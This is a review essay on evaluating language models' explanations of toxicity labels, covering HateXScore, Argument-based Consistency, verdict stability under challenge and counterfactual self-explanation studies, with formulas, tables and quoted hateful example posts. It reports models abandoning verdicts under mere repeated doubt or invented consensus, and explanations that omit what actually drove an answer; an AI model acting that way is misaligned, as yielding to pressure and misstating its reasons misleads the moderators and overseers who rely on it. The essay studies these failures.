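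Other examples are more debatable. One HateXplain post, labeled non-hateful, complains that people are lying before noon and refers to them with a commonly reclaimed slur for Black people. A model called the post hateful. Its explanation was that the slur is derogatory and the post implies that Black people are dishonest. The appendix lists two different scores for this explanation, 0.80 and 1.0. Hu and Lee acknowledge that annotators may have read the slur as in-group slang, but suggest that the explanation may be more reliable than the label.

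The high score is weak evidence for that. A model that gives the slur too much weight will quote it, and the model's probability will fall sharply when the software masks the slur. The more the model relies on the slur alone, the higher its QF will be, so the bias that caused the mistake can also raise the score. Relying on the slur isn't always a mistake, though. Eilertsen and colleagues describe a friendly post with the same slur, which their model correctly labeled inoffensive while giving the slur 99% of its attention. The slur's importance to a model therefore doesn't show whether a post is hateful.

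Hu and Lee's test of altered explanations contains another possible mistake. A post labeled non-hateful calls the Ku Klux Klan despicable and says that "white trash" is an insult to styrofoam. The unaltered explanation is fluent and well organized, and it scores 1.0. It calls the post hateful because "white trash" is a slur against white people. This may well be wrong, since the post's target is presumably the Klan, and the explanation itself describes the remark about the Klan as criticism of an extremist organization.

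When a model's verdict contradicts the dataset's label, a high score can therefore mean that the label is doubtful or that the model has justified a mistake well. To distinguish these cases, researchers could have annotators judge each text before seeing any explanation, then show some of them an explanation for the model's verdict and others an equally fluent one for the opposite verdict. SMARTER's models already write explanations for whichever label they are given, so both kinds would be easy to produce. If annotators mostly followed whichever explanation they saw, their agreement with high-scoring verdicts would be weak evidence about whether the labels are right.

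### Other ways to find label errors

Independent evidence suggests that a model's apparent errors are a good place to look for bad labels. Eilertsen and colleagues reviewed 597 model errors on HateXplain posts and doubted the labels of 335 (56%). They didn't give the posts that the model got right the same review, so it is unclear how much higher this rate is than the rate in HateXplain as a whole. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) reports that language models given clear criteria and a few examples can identify annotation errors in casual and non-mainstream language. It also warns that annotators who don't know a community's language may misread remarks meant for that community.

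*VariErr NLI* (2024) uses explanations more directly, but for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. Annotators first chose labels and explained them. Months later, they judged whether their own and their colleagues' explanations made sense. In one example, a label counts as an error because the annotator who chose it no longer accepted their own explanation, even though a colleague did. Other labels for the same item can still be valid alternatives.

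This procedure tests whether the person who gave a reason still stands by it, which HateXScore can't do for a dataset's labels. It is also slow, taking each annotator about 41 hours for 500 items over the two rounds. *EVADE* (2025) has language models write and check the explanations instead. This takes less annotator time but brings back the risk that a model will approve an explanation that is fluent but wrong.

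### What the group lists miss

The choice of list can affect the score more than the explanation does. The English UN list printed in the paper does not include women, while Meta's does. Suppose a model correctly explains that a joke demeans women, and masking the words it quotes lowers the probability by 0.5. The explanation scores 0.875 with Meta's list but only 0.375 with the UN list, because it then fails both the group check and the consistency check. Hu and Lee used the UN list for HateXplain, where annotators could select women as a target group.

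Some of these differences reflect real policy choices. YouTube's list includes military veterans and the UN list does not, so an explanation that names veterans should count under one policy but not the other. The omission of women from the English UN list looks more like an oversight, since the Korean list begins with women and girls and the Chinese list includes women. An explanation that names women could therefore pass in Korean and fail in English. Hu and Lee say their matching can detect the phrase "transgender women community," but the English UN list contains neither "transgender" nor "women."

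Literal matching causes further problems. The list includes "mexico" but not "Mexican," so an explanation that a tweet calls Mexicans incompetent might get no credit for naming them. It also includes "chad," so an explanation of an insult to a man named Chad might get credit for naming a nationality. The grammatical check may catch some of these errors, but the paper doesn't report how often.

The TGI formula also doesn't check whether the group named in the explanation is the one the text attacks. An explanation that named Muslims as the target of a joke about Black people would get full credit. GPT-4o probably made few such mistakes, since the software usually agreed with annotators who were checking for the right group, but weaker models may make more. Hu and Lee acknowledge a related problem with posts that attack several groups, since an explanation only has to name one of them.

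They also say they tested explanations with invented target groups, but their printed example makes only simpler changes to the explanation of the Klan post. Replacing "white trash" with "white bubble" lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.5, as did removing the statement that the slur targets white people. The second result is odd because the explanation still contained "white," which is on the UN list.

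None of the four formulas measures how well the explanation's reasoning connects the quotation to the verdict. A model could write, "The phrase 'one of them' is a warm compliment to immigrants. The text is hateful." If masking the phrase lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, and the explanation passed the grammatical check, it would also score 0.875.

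## Argument-based Consistency and whether a model stands by its reasons

A model can pass all of HateXScore's checks with reasons that don't support its verdict. One test of that support is to show the model its reasons again and ask whether they are enough. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2026) built six scores on this idea, together called Argument-based Consistency (ArC), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*. The largest model they tested nearly always accepted its full list of reasons but usually rejected each reason on its own. They consider this a failure of reasoning, but that judgment depends on two doubtful assumptions about toxicity.

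### An explanation as an argument

Mothilal and colleagues treat an explanation as an argument for a stance on whether a text is toxic. They draw on informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in everyday language. A widely used test from Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair requires an argument's premises to be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. Someone who calls the sentence about the building toxic because it is 13 words long gives an acceptable but irrelevant reason. "It refers to immigrants" is relevant but not sufficient, since people can mention immigrants without attacking them.

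ArC tests relevance and sufficiency but not acceptability. Mothilal and colleagues assume that some audience would accept an ideal reasoner's premises. An explanation that wrongly takes "them" to mean immigrants could therefore score as well as an accurate one. One of the paper's examples is a text that calls science a male endeavor. Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, judged it non-toxic, giving as one reason that the text makes no generalizations based on gender. That reason is hard to accept, but none of the six scores would reflect the problem.

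Mothilal and colleagues add two requirements for individual reasons. If the stance is "toxic," each reason should be enough on its own to justify it, which they call reason sufficiency. If the stance is "non-toxic," each reason should be necessary. Reason sufficiency is about what justifies a stance, whereas token sufficiency is about what keeps a model's prediction the same.

### What the change of name concedes

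An earlier version of the paper, *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), had the same six scores but described them as measures of Human-Aligned Faithfulness, the extent to which a model's explanations match those of a rational human under ideal conditions.

The new name drops the old one's references to humans and faithfulness, which were both misleading. No humans took part in the study, and the researchers derived their standard from the philosophical literature and never checked it against how people justify their judgments. The scores also don't measure whether an explanation reflects the model's own decision process.

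It is a better name, although a low score doesn't always mean that a model contradicted itself. The model may just require more or fewer reasons for a verdict than Mothilal and colleagues do.

### Three rounds of questions

Suppose a model receives the sentence about the building along with the earlier messages about immigrants. The first prompt asks whether the text is toxic and requests reasons that are "non-redundant and jointly sufficient." The model answers that it is toxic and gives three reasons:

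1. "One of them" treats immigrants as outsiders.
2. "You can always tell" implies that they are all alike.
3. The sentence suggests that a building gets worse when immigrants move in.

In the second round, the model sees the text and all three reasons in two separate prompts. In one, it must say whether the verdict requires any additional reason based only on the text, and in the other, whether it requires one based on outside information. The ideal answer to both is no, with no further reasons. If the model brings up the history of the phrase "one of them," that counts against its original explanation, which should have included every reason the verdict needed.

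The third round depends on the verdict. Because the model called the text toxic, it receives three more prompts, each containing the text and only one of the reasons, and must decide whether any additional reason is required. The ideal answer is again no.

In the thread about trombone players, the model might call the text non-toxic because "them" refers to trombonists, the complaint is a joke about noise, and nobody suggests keeping trombonists out. Each prompt in the third round would leave out one of these reasons and show the other two. This time the ideal answer is yes, because a reason is missing.

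Each prompt starts a new conversation and is written without saying that the model produced the reasons. ArC therefore tests whether a model accepts its own reasons when they are not identified as its own. This differs from a person standing by their reasons under questioning, because the person knows the reasons are theirs.

### How ArC measures confidence

All six scores use the model's confidence in what it wrote, which comes from the probabilities it assigned to its own words. Mothilal and colleagues use a method that Duan and colleagues published in 2023, which gives more weight to words that matter more to a sentence's meaning. For a reason whose words (strictly, tokens) have probabilities *p*ᵢ and weights *w*ᵢ,

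U = sum of *w*ᵢ × (−log *p*ᵢ)

C = e^(−U)

where U is the model's uncertainty and C its confidence. To find the weights, another model compares the sentence with and without each word. The more the meaning changes, the higher the word's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

If the three words in the reason "immigrants are outsiders" have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 and weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the reason's uncertainty is about 0.46 and its confidence is e^(−0.46) ≈ 0.63. With equal weights, the confidence would be 0.74. It is lower here because the model was least sure of "outsiders," the word that matters most.

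### The six scores

**Strength of support (SoS)** measures how confidently the model gave its reasons and how closely they relate to the text. If *g* is the similarity between a reason and the text,

SoS = average of (0.8 × C + 0.2 × *g*)

over all the reasons. With a mean confidence of 0.6 and a mean similarity of 0.4, SoS is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Reasons with no similarity to the text at all would still score 0.48, so SoS is mostly a measure of confidence.

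**Diversity in support (DiS)** measures how much the reasons differ from each other. For every pair, the researchers multiply the dissimilarity, *h* = 1 − *g*, by the confidence:

DiS = average of (*h* × C)

Two reasons with a similarity of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.6 each would score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

**Unused internal information (UII)** and **unused external information (UEI)** apply to any new reasons the model gives in the second round. They share a formula, but UII covers reasons from the text and UEI covers reasons from outside it:

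UII or UEI = average of (0.5 × C + 0.5 × D)

D measures how much a new reason differs from the original ones. Lower scores are better, because when the model confidently adds a novel reason, this suggests that its first explanation left something out.

**Reason sufficiency (RS)** applies to each reason for a toxic verdict:

RS = *w* × C × (1 − I)

C is now the model's confidence in its answer about whether the reason is enough. The weight *w* is 1 if the model answers that the reason is enough, 0.5 if its answer is doubtful, and 0.1 if it answers that more is needed. I is the average confidence and novelty of any further reasons the model lists, or 0 if it lists none.

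Suppose the model is given only the third reason, that a building gets worse when immigrants move in. It answers with a confidence of 0.8 that no other reason is required, and adds none. RS is 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If it gives the same answer but adds a reason with a confidence of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.4, I is 0.5 and RS falls to 0.4. If it instead answers that another reason is required and supplies that same one, RS is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04.

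**Reason necessity (RN)** applies to each reason for a non-toxic verdict:

RN = *w* × C × I

The weight is now high when the model answers that something is missing. I is the average of the model's confidence in the new reason and its original confidence in the removed reason, with the latter multiplied by the similarity between the two reasons. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.8 that something is missing and 0.7 in the new reason. If the similarity is 0.5 and the original confidence in the removed reason was 0.6, then I = (0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6)/2 = 0.5 and RN = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

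### What the models answered

Mothilal and colleagues took 1,024 texts from each of five datasets: Civil Comments, HateXplain, RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen and Implicit Toxicity, a set of subtly toxic replies written by an early Llama model. They chose mostly texts labeled toxic. They tested four models from 2024: three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Ministral 8B.

The table shows each model's average over the five datasets.

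| Model | SoS | DiS | UII | UEI | RS | RN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.600 | 0.293 | 0.537 | 0.540 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Llama 8B | 0.565 | 0.299 | 0.534 | 0.547 | 0.363 | 0.108 |
| Llama 70B | 0.704 | 0.378 | 0.635 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.548 | 0.293 | 0.501 | 0.512 | 0.036 | 0.297 |

Some of these averages are misleading unless they are read alongside the models' answers. Llama 70B has the worst UII and UEI, but these scores cover only the texts for which a model gave new reasons. Llama 70B rarely gave any, so its UII is based on 265 of about 5,000 texts.

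The next table shows how often the models gave the ideal answers under ArC. Each range runs from the dataset with the lowest rate to the one with the highest. The last column shows how often a model's answer did not address the question, for example by repeating that the text is toxic.

| Model | Full set is enough | One reason is enough (toxic) | More is needed without one reason (non-toxic) | Missed the question |
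|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 13–45% | 1–3% | 5–7% | 9–91% |
| Llama 8B | 34–67% | 73–81% | 12–28% | 0–40% |
| Llama 70B | 89–98% | 8–30% | 1–9% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 0% | 0% | 44–73% | 27–70% |

Llama 70B accepted its full set of reasons in more than 90% of cases on average but rarely accepted a single reason. Llama 8B was the only model that usually accepted a single reason, but its average RS was only 0.363, partly because it often listed more reasons anyway. The paper reports an average below 0.08 for the other models, which is true of the three combined, but Llama 70B's average is 0.099.

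Ministral's RN is the highest by far, but this doesn't show that it detected which reasons were missing, because a model that always requests more reasons will be right whenever one is missing. When the researchers removed a reason, all its answers either requested more or didn't address the question. Its answers were much the same for complete sets, and it accepted a set as sufficient only three times in the whole study.

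RN is also based on few texts, because the researchers selected toxic ones. They could calculate Ministral's RN for only 279 texts, including just two from HateXplain. A better measure would compare each model's answers about the same text with and without the removed reason. Ministral would then get no credit for habitually answering that more reasons are needed, nor would a model that never gives that answer.

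The paper's most convincing example of a failure comes from Llama 8B. A commenter calls a businessman a bastard who should be "drawn and quartered" because the commenter's spouse is about to lose a pension. Llama 8B labeled the comment toxic and gave four reasons. When given the reasons one at a time, it rejected the first, about the profanity and violent language (RS of 0.04), but accepted the third, which is mostly about the lost pension and the comment's negative tone (0.80). The first reason is stronger, so no sensible standard would reject it and accept the third.

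### Is one reason enough to make a text toxic?

Most of the other failures depend on the two requirements for individual reasons. Both follow from a single rule. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the things that could make a text toxic, such as a slur, a threat and a demeaning stereotype, then

toxic = F₁ or F₂ or F₃

non-toxic = not F₁ and not F₂ and not F₃

Under this rule, any one factor is enough to make a text toxic, and a text is non-toxic only if every factor is absent.

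But some texts are toxic only because of how their parts combine. For example, a man might post about a woman who has blocked him: "She works at the library. She leaves at nine. She walks home alone." Each fact is harmless by itself, but together they sound like a threat. If a model listed the three details as separate reasons, it would be correct to rate each one insufficient on its own.

Mothilal and colleagues defend the rule as a precaution. They argue that if swearing or a sign of discrimination were not enough on its own to make a text toxic, the threshold for toxicity would be too high for safe communication in most cases. A platform could reasonably adopt that policy, but logic doesn't require it, and many people would reject it. The rule would make "Holy shit, congratulations!" toxic, and it conflicts with TRuST's rule about harmless readings.

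They could also reply that the three details aren't separate reasons but parts of one, the threat they add up to. That would save the rule, but the result would then depend on how a model divides up its explanation. A model that wrote "together, these details threaten her" would pass, while one that listed the details would fail, even if both understood the post equally well.

The sentence about the building has the same problem. The third reason, that immigrants make a building worse, might well be enough. The second reason, that "you can always tell" implies they are all alike, is not enough, because it applies equally to the remark about trombonists. A careful model should reject it as insufficient, and that answer would lower the model's ArC score.

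The first prompt makes things worse by asking for reasons that are "non-redundant and jointly sufficient." Mothilal and colleagues measure redundancy by how similar the reasons are in meaning. But a model could take the phrase to mean that the verdict needs every reason on the list, so no single reason would be enough. Llama 70B's answers about toxic texts are consistent with this strict reading.

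Some of Llama 70B's other answers are harder to justify. A single reason, such as a slur aimed at a group, should be enough for many HateXplain posts, but Llama 70B accepted a single reason for these posts only 26% of the time. Llama 8B also made some plain mistakes, despite its higher score. When it was given a text that denies Muslims the right to freedom of religion and a reason that pointed this out, it still answered that another reason was needed.

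### Does a harmless text need every reason?

The rule for non-toxic texts is harder to defend, because one reason can be enough to show that a text is non-toxic. Suppose someone writes, "My landlord told a family that 'people like you' ruin buildings. He should be ashamed." A model might call this non-toxic because the writer quotes the landlord to condemn him, the tone is calm, and there are no slurs. The explanation is still complete without the reason about tone, but under ArC the model is supposed to indicate that something is missing.

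Mothilal and colleagues argue that each reason rules out a source of toxicity relevant to the text, so leaving one out leaves that possibility open. This makes sense for a checklist. If a platform requires reviewers to rule out slurs, threats and harassment before they clear a post, a report that covers only two is incomplete. But "the writer is condemning the remark" explains why the hostile words in a post don't count against the writer, even though the words are still there. The rule doesn't account for reasons of that kind.

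The prompt also states that the text is non-toxic before asking whether the model needs more reasons. If a model treats posts as harmless until shown otherwise, it may sensibly answer that two reasons are enough, or that none are needed. Llama 70B's answers fit this view quite well, since they called for several reasons when the text was toxic and fewer when it was harmless. This may not be how the model arrived at its answers, but the pattern is at least as coherent as the one the researchers wanted.

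To help settle this, researchers could show moderators the same texts with single reasons or incomplete lists and ask them the same questions. If most moderators accepted single reasons for toxic texts and noticed the gaps in the incomplete lists, the two requirements would fairly describe good reasoning. If they didn't, a model could lose points for reasoning as people do.

### Bad reasoning or a misunderstood question?

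The smaller models often did not answer the question they were asked. When Mothilal and colleagues asked Llama 3B about single reasons for toxic texts, 60% to 75% of its responses failed in this way. For non-toxic texts with one reason removed, 75% to 91% did. These responses typically repeated that the text was toxic and added more reasons. Llama 8B also refused to explain about 3% of the texts, apparently because it treated the request for an explanation as a request for toxic content.

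These faults matter in a moderation tool, but the models may have struggled with the form of the question rather than with reasoning about toxicity. Researchers could check this with a subject that nobody disputes, for example by asking whether "it ends in 4" is enough to show that 374 is even. If Llama 3B answered that badly too, its low scores would be weak evidence that it reasons poorly about toxicity.

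The wording of the prompts also encourages some of the contradictions that the scores penalize. The prompts ask whether another reason is required, then instruct the model to provide any additional reasons it has identified. A model could reasonably answer that no more reasons are required and still list others. For one HateXplain post, Llama 70B answered that its reasons were sufficient, then listed four more that "could be considered." It received a poor UEI of 0.64, although its answer was not contradictory. Asking for the decision and the extra reasons in separate prompts would avoid this problem.

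### What confidence leaves out

Confidence is a questionable measure of reasoning, even with the extra weight on important words. A stock phrase such as "the text promotes harmful stereotypes" is easy to predict after a request to explain toxicity, so a model may well write it with high confidence regardless of the text's content. A specific account of what "them" refers to is harder to predict because there are many ways to word it. SoS could therefore give the vaguer explanation a better score. Differences between models are also hard to interpret, since some models assign higher probabilities to their own words than others do.

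Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether confidence corresponds to correctness. They argue that a model that understands the task well should be able to give the desired answer with little uncertainty. That may be true, but a model can also be confidently wrong. Ministral defended the text about science without any sign of doubt.

The 2026 version tests whether the scores respond to deliberate changes in the reasons. Transferring reasons from other texts and halving their confidence lowered SoS by 17% and DiS by 22%. But both formulas include confidence, so halving it was bound to lower both scores. Removing a quarter of the unwanted extra reasons raised RS by 7%, which also follows from the formula. These checks show that the arithmetic works as intended, but not that a higher score means a better explanation.

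Nobody has provided that evidence yet. The researchers list the lack of this validation as a limitation and note that no benchmark exists for what they are trying to measure. They still conclude from SoS and DiS that the models' explanations are highly plausible, without having had people rate them.

The scores also require the probabilities a model assigns to its words. *Jagged Judges* notes that many companies no longer provide these for their leading models, partly because they can help outsiders copy a model. ArC's scores therefore can't be computed for many of the models that platforms might want to test. But the plain answers in the second table require no probabilities and are easier to interpret. Researchers could put the same questions to any model that can hold a conversation.

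### How newer models' verdicts hold up

*Jagged Judges*, a study that Meta researchers published in August 2026, tests whether newer models keep their verdicts rather than whether they accept their reasons. It covers nine models from four companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4.1. In one task, the models judge 100 contestable statements from ToxiGen, either labeling each one toxic or benign or rating it on a scale from 1 to 5.

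The verdicts were fairly stable when nothing important changed. For the choice between toxic and benign, the rate of change was 5.1% when the researchers repeated the same prompt ten times and 8.3% when they added random characters that the model was told to ignore. Reversing the order of the two opposing arguments changed 2.8% of verdicts. On the five-point scale, where only a substantial move counts as a change, all three rates were below 2%. The researchers did not paraphrase the prompts, because even a small change in a policy's wording can change what it prohibits. The results therefore don't show how the models would respond to a reworded policy.

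Pressure had a much larger effect. The researchers challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. The table shows the share of ToxiGen verdicts that changed, averaged over the nine models.

| Challenge | Toxic or benign | Scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 18.8% | 10.2% |
| A counterargument | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| A counterargument credited to an expert | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Three invented reviewers who all disagree | 25.1% | 19.3% |
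| A random mix of the above | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| Another model that adapts its arguments | 68.6% | 62.4% |

When the models had to choose between toxic and benign, repeatedly asking whether they were sure changed more verdicts than giving them a counterargument. A model that weighs reasons should change its verdict more often after a counterargument, since "Are you sure?" contains no new information.

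The figures for the adaptive challenge make the problem look worse than it is, because three different models took turns as the persuader and the study counts a verdict as changed if any of them succeeded. The statements were also hard. On a more typical sample from a different dataset, about the safety of chatbot responses, the share of verdicts changed by the simpler challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive challenge worked just as well.

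Models from the same company could respond very differently to challenges. Averaged over the six kinds of challenge, the reasoning version of Grok-4.1 kept 92% of its toxic-or-benign verdicts, the most of any model, while the ordinary version kept 57%, the least. GPT-5.4 kept 59%, fewer than the older GPT-5.2 at 77%. Yet across all the study's tasks, the reasoning version of Grok-4.1 was also the most likely to change its answer when it simply received the same prompt again.

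Changing a verdict can be reasonable. Someone who calls the sentence about the building toxic should reconsider after learning that the neighbors were discussing trombonists. In *Jagged Judges*, verdicts tended to change most often on statements that the nine models had disagreed about before any challenge, which suggests that some of the instability came from ambiguous texts. The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show how many verdicts people would change under the same pressure.

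Across the five datasets with correct answers, between 56% and 63% of the changes under the simpler challenges moved away from the correct answer, as did 70% under the adaptive one. These figures don't show that the models were more likely to change right answers than wrong ones. If a model starts out right on about 70% of two-way verdicts and then changes some at random, about 70% of the changes will be for the worse. Testing for a difference would require comparing the share of right verdicts that changed with the share of wrong verdicts that changed.

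Combining the two studies' methods would show whether a model's change of verdict was related to its reasons. After a model changed its verdict on the sentence about the building, researchers could show it the three original reasons and ask which ones it no longer accepted. If it had been told about the trombonists, it should drop the claim that the sentence is about immigrants. If it had only been asked "Are you sure?" and still accepted all three reasons, it would have changed its verdict without identifying a fault in its argument.

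## Counterfactual tests of whether the stated reasons drove the label

In a counterfactual test, the tester edits something in the text that an explanation cites or leaves out, then checks whether the label changes as the explanation implies. HateXScore's masking check is a simple version of this test. ArC instead leaves the text unchanged and shows the model its reasons again. Most of the counterfactual evidence on newer models comes from film reviews, tables of personal data and similar material, which are easier to edit cleanly than toxic text.

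### Editing what an explanation cites and what it omits

Suppose a model labels "You can always tell when one of them has moved into the building" toxic in the thread about immigrants. It explains that "one of them" refers to immigrants and treats them as outsiders. A tester then replaces "one of them" with "a drummer." If the stated reason drove the label, the model should now label the sentence non-toxic. If the label is still "toxic," something else was enough to produce it, perhaps the hostile messages earlier in the thread.

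The tester can also change something the explanation does not mention. Suppose the model explained only that the sentence generalizes about a group. The tester keeps the sentence but rewrites the thread so that the neighbors are discussing retirees. The sentence still generalizes about a group, so the label should stay the same. If the label changes, the particular group mattered and the explanation left it out.

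| Edit | Label changes | Label stays |
|---|---|---|
| To something the explanation cites | Fits the explanation | The cited reason was not needed |
| To something the explanation omits | The explanation left out an influence | Fits the explanation |

The table applies only when the explanation implies a definite test result. If a model gives three reasons and each is enough to justify the label, removing one should not change the label. The tester has to work out the expected result from the explanation before running the test, and many explanations are too vague for that.

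A label can also change by chance. The newer models in *Jagged Judges* changed about 5% of their toxic-or-benign verdicts when they received the same prompt again. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, therefore ask how an edit changes the probability of a result. In one case study, on toxicity, they look for the words in a prompt that lead a model to write something toxic, not for the reasons behind a label.

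*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies both halves of the test to medical questions. For one patient, a Claude model's answer depended most on the patient's living conditions and medical history, but the model's explanations frequently omitted both. They always mentioned the physical examination results, which had almost no effect on the answer. A doctor would probably still find those explanations sensible, because examinations usually matter.

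Researchers have used the second half of the test on toxicity classifiers for years, without explanations. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) has a language model rewrite harmless texts following instructions such as "make this not about Muslims," and people check the rewrites. If a classifier flags the original but not the rewrite, the mention of Muslims probably caused the false alarm.

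### When the model writes the edit

A tester can also ask the model to make the edit. The model labels a text, tries to flip that label by changing the text as little as possible, and then labels the new version. This self-generated counterfactual serves as an explanation because it identifies what would have to differ in the text for the label to change.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested this on four Llama 3 models and six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets from the ERASER benchmark, neither of which involves toxic or hateful text. One contains film reviews, which the models labeled positive or negative. The other, e-SNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the models decided whether one followed from the other.

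They measured three things:

- **Flip rate** is the share of edits that changed the model's label.
- **Closeness** is 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text.
- **Evidence-supported modification precision (ESMP)** is the share of edits that fall inside words people had marked as evidence.

Suppose annotators marked "one of them" and a model rewrote the sentence as "You can always tell when a drummer has moved into the street." The model made three word edits inside the marked phrase and one outside, so ESMP is 3/4 and closeness is 1 − 4/13 ≈ 0.69.

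The table shows results for the basic prompt.

| Model | Reviews: flip rate | Closeness | ESMP | e-SNLI: flip rate | Closeness | ESMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Llama 8B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Llama 70B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
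| Qwen 72B | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

The smallest models could barely do the task, while the largest usually changed their own labels. Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in size adds about 12 percentage points to the flip rate on average, but Llama 70B did hardly better than Llama 8B on reviews.

The match with human evidence is harder to judge. Llama 1B almost never flipped its label on a review, yet a third of its edits still fell inside the words that people had marked as evidence. The right baseline for Llama 70B's 0.44 is therefore around a third rather than zero.

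A flipped label also doesn't show which part of an edit caused the flip. In the paper's sample prompt, the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." The new version replaces every criticism with praise, so it would flip almost any classifier's label.

In another condition, the models first listed the words behind their label and then edited only those. This raised average ESMP from 0.40 to 0.46 but barely changed the average flip rate, which went from 0.62 to 0.63. The paper's discussion describes this as a loss of faithfulness, which is true for the three largest Qwen models, but the flip rate rose in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. It is safer to conclude that the explanations looked more human but did not become clearly more faithful.

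Earlier results suggest these flip rates depend heavily on the task and the setup. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six datasets, again without toxic text. On math problems, most models' edits produced the intended answer less than 10% of the time. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B was asked to rewrite a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

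Larger models weren't always better in that study. When the models predicted people's incomes, 68% of Mistral 7B's edits produced the intended answer, compared with 53% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Keeping the earlier conversation in the larger model's context raised its rate to 99%. That conversation included the answer the edit was supposed to produce, so only a fresh conversation gives a fair test.

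### Do models know what would change their answers?

Two studies with overlapping teams seem to disagree about whether a model's stated reasons drive its labels. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that self-generated counterfactuals are unreliable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations help observers predict a model's answers. Neither study used toxic text in its main experiments.

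The 2025 study used three small sets of invented cases about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each set contained every possible combination of a few features, such as age and education. The researchers could therefore collect a model's answer to every case and find the smallest change that would flip it, which nobody can do for ordinary sentences. They measured how far each successful edit overshot:

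excess distance = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest case that flips the answer

The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between the two most different cases. If the nearest case that flips the label is 0.10 away and the model's case is 0.52 away, the excess is 0.42.

When the prompt for the house-price task did not ask for a small edit, all of the edits by OpenAI's o3 worked, but many were far larger than necessary. When o3 had to make a house expensive, it chose the biggest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms and four bathrooms. An owner would learn very little from such an edit about what kept the house below the price threshold.

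When the prompt asked for the smallest possible edit, the seven models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36%. DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer in the 30 chains of thought that the researchers read, and it often wrote about the classifier as if that were a different system. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

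The 2026 study measured something less demanding, the share of an observer's wrong predictions that the explanation eliminates:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. The actual increases in accuracy were between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points.

Both findings can be true because a model can describe what pushes its answer in one direction without being able to identify where the answer flips. Similarly, someone who dislikes salty soup can help a friend guess which soups they will send back without knowing how many grams of salt would be too much. The 2025 study tested whether models could identify the point where their answers flip. The 2026 study tested whether explanations improved predictions of a model's answers on average, which can happen even if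 many explanations don't help and some mislead.

This also helps explain why Kalyvas and colleagues got high flip rates even though their prompt asked for minimal edits. Praise and criticism are easy to swap, and the study could not measure whether the edits were larger than necessary, because nobody knew the smallest edit that would have flipped each review.

A moderation model might show the same pattern. If its explanation is that it flags generalizations about immigrants, a moderator can reasonably expect it to pass the sentence about the drummer. If the moderator asks for the smallest acceptable edit, the model might produce "one of those people" and then flag that too. The average gain was much lower for moral dilemmas (6%) than for diabetes diagnosis (43%). Judging toxicity may be closer to the dilemmas because it partly depends on values, but this would need to be tested on toxic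 text.

### Why toxic text is hard to edit

Replacing "one of them" with "a drummer" changes at least three things. The target is no longer immigrants, the dismissive wording is gone, and the remark now reads as a joke. If the label changes, the tester can't tell which of these was responsible. Separating the target from the wording takes four versions:

| | Immigrants | Drummers |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissive wording | "one of those immigrants" | "one of those drummers" |
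| Plain wording | "an immigrant" | "a drummer" |

If the model flags both versions about immigrants and neither about drummers, the target is driving the label. If it flags only the two dismissive versions, the wording is driving it. Flagging only "one of those immigrants" would suggest that the label depends on both the target and the wording. Tone still complicates the comparison, because a complaint about drummers sounds like a joke however the tester words it.

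Instructions for editing hate speech have the same problem. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) includes a prompt that asks models to remove the hate from a message with as few changes as possible. For one message, the recommended edit changes "weird when girls have ugly handwriting or when boys have good writing" to "nice when girls have beautiful handwriting or when boys have beautiful writing." The edit changes only a few words, but it both turns disapproval into praise and removes the double standard. It makes good training data, but it would be a poor test of an explanation that cited only the double standard.

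Implicit toxicity may not depend on any single word. In the post about the woman who works at the library, leaves at nine and walks home alone, any two of the details still sound menacing. A model could sensibly keep the label "toxic" after each single deletion, so removing one detail at a time would make it look as if none of them mattered.

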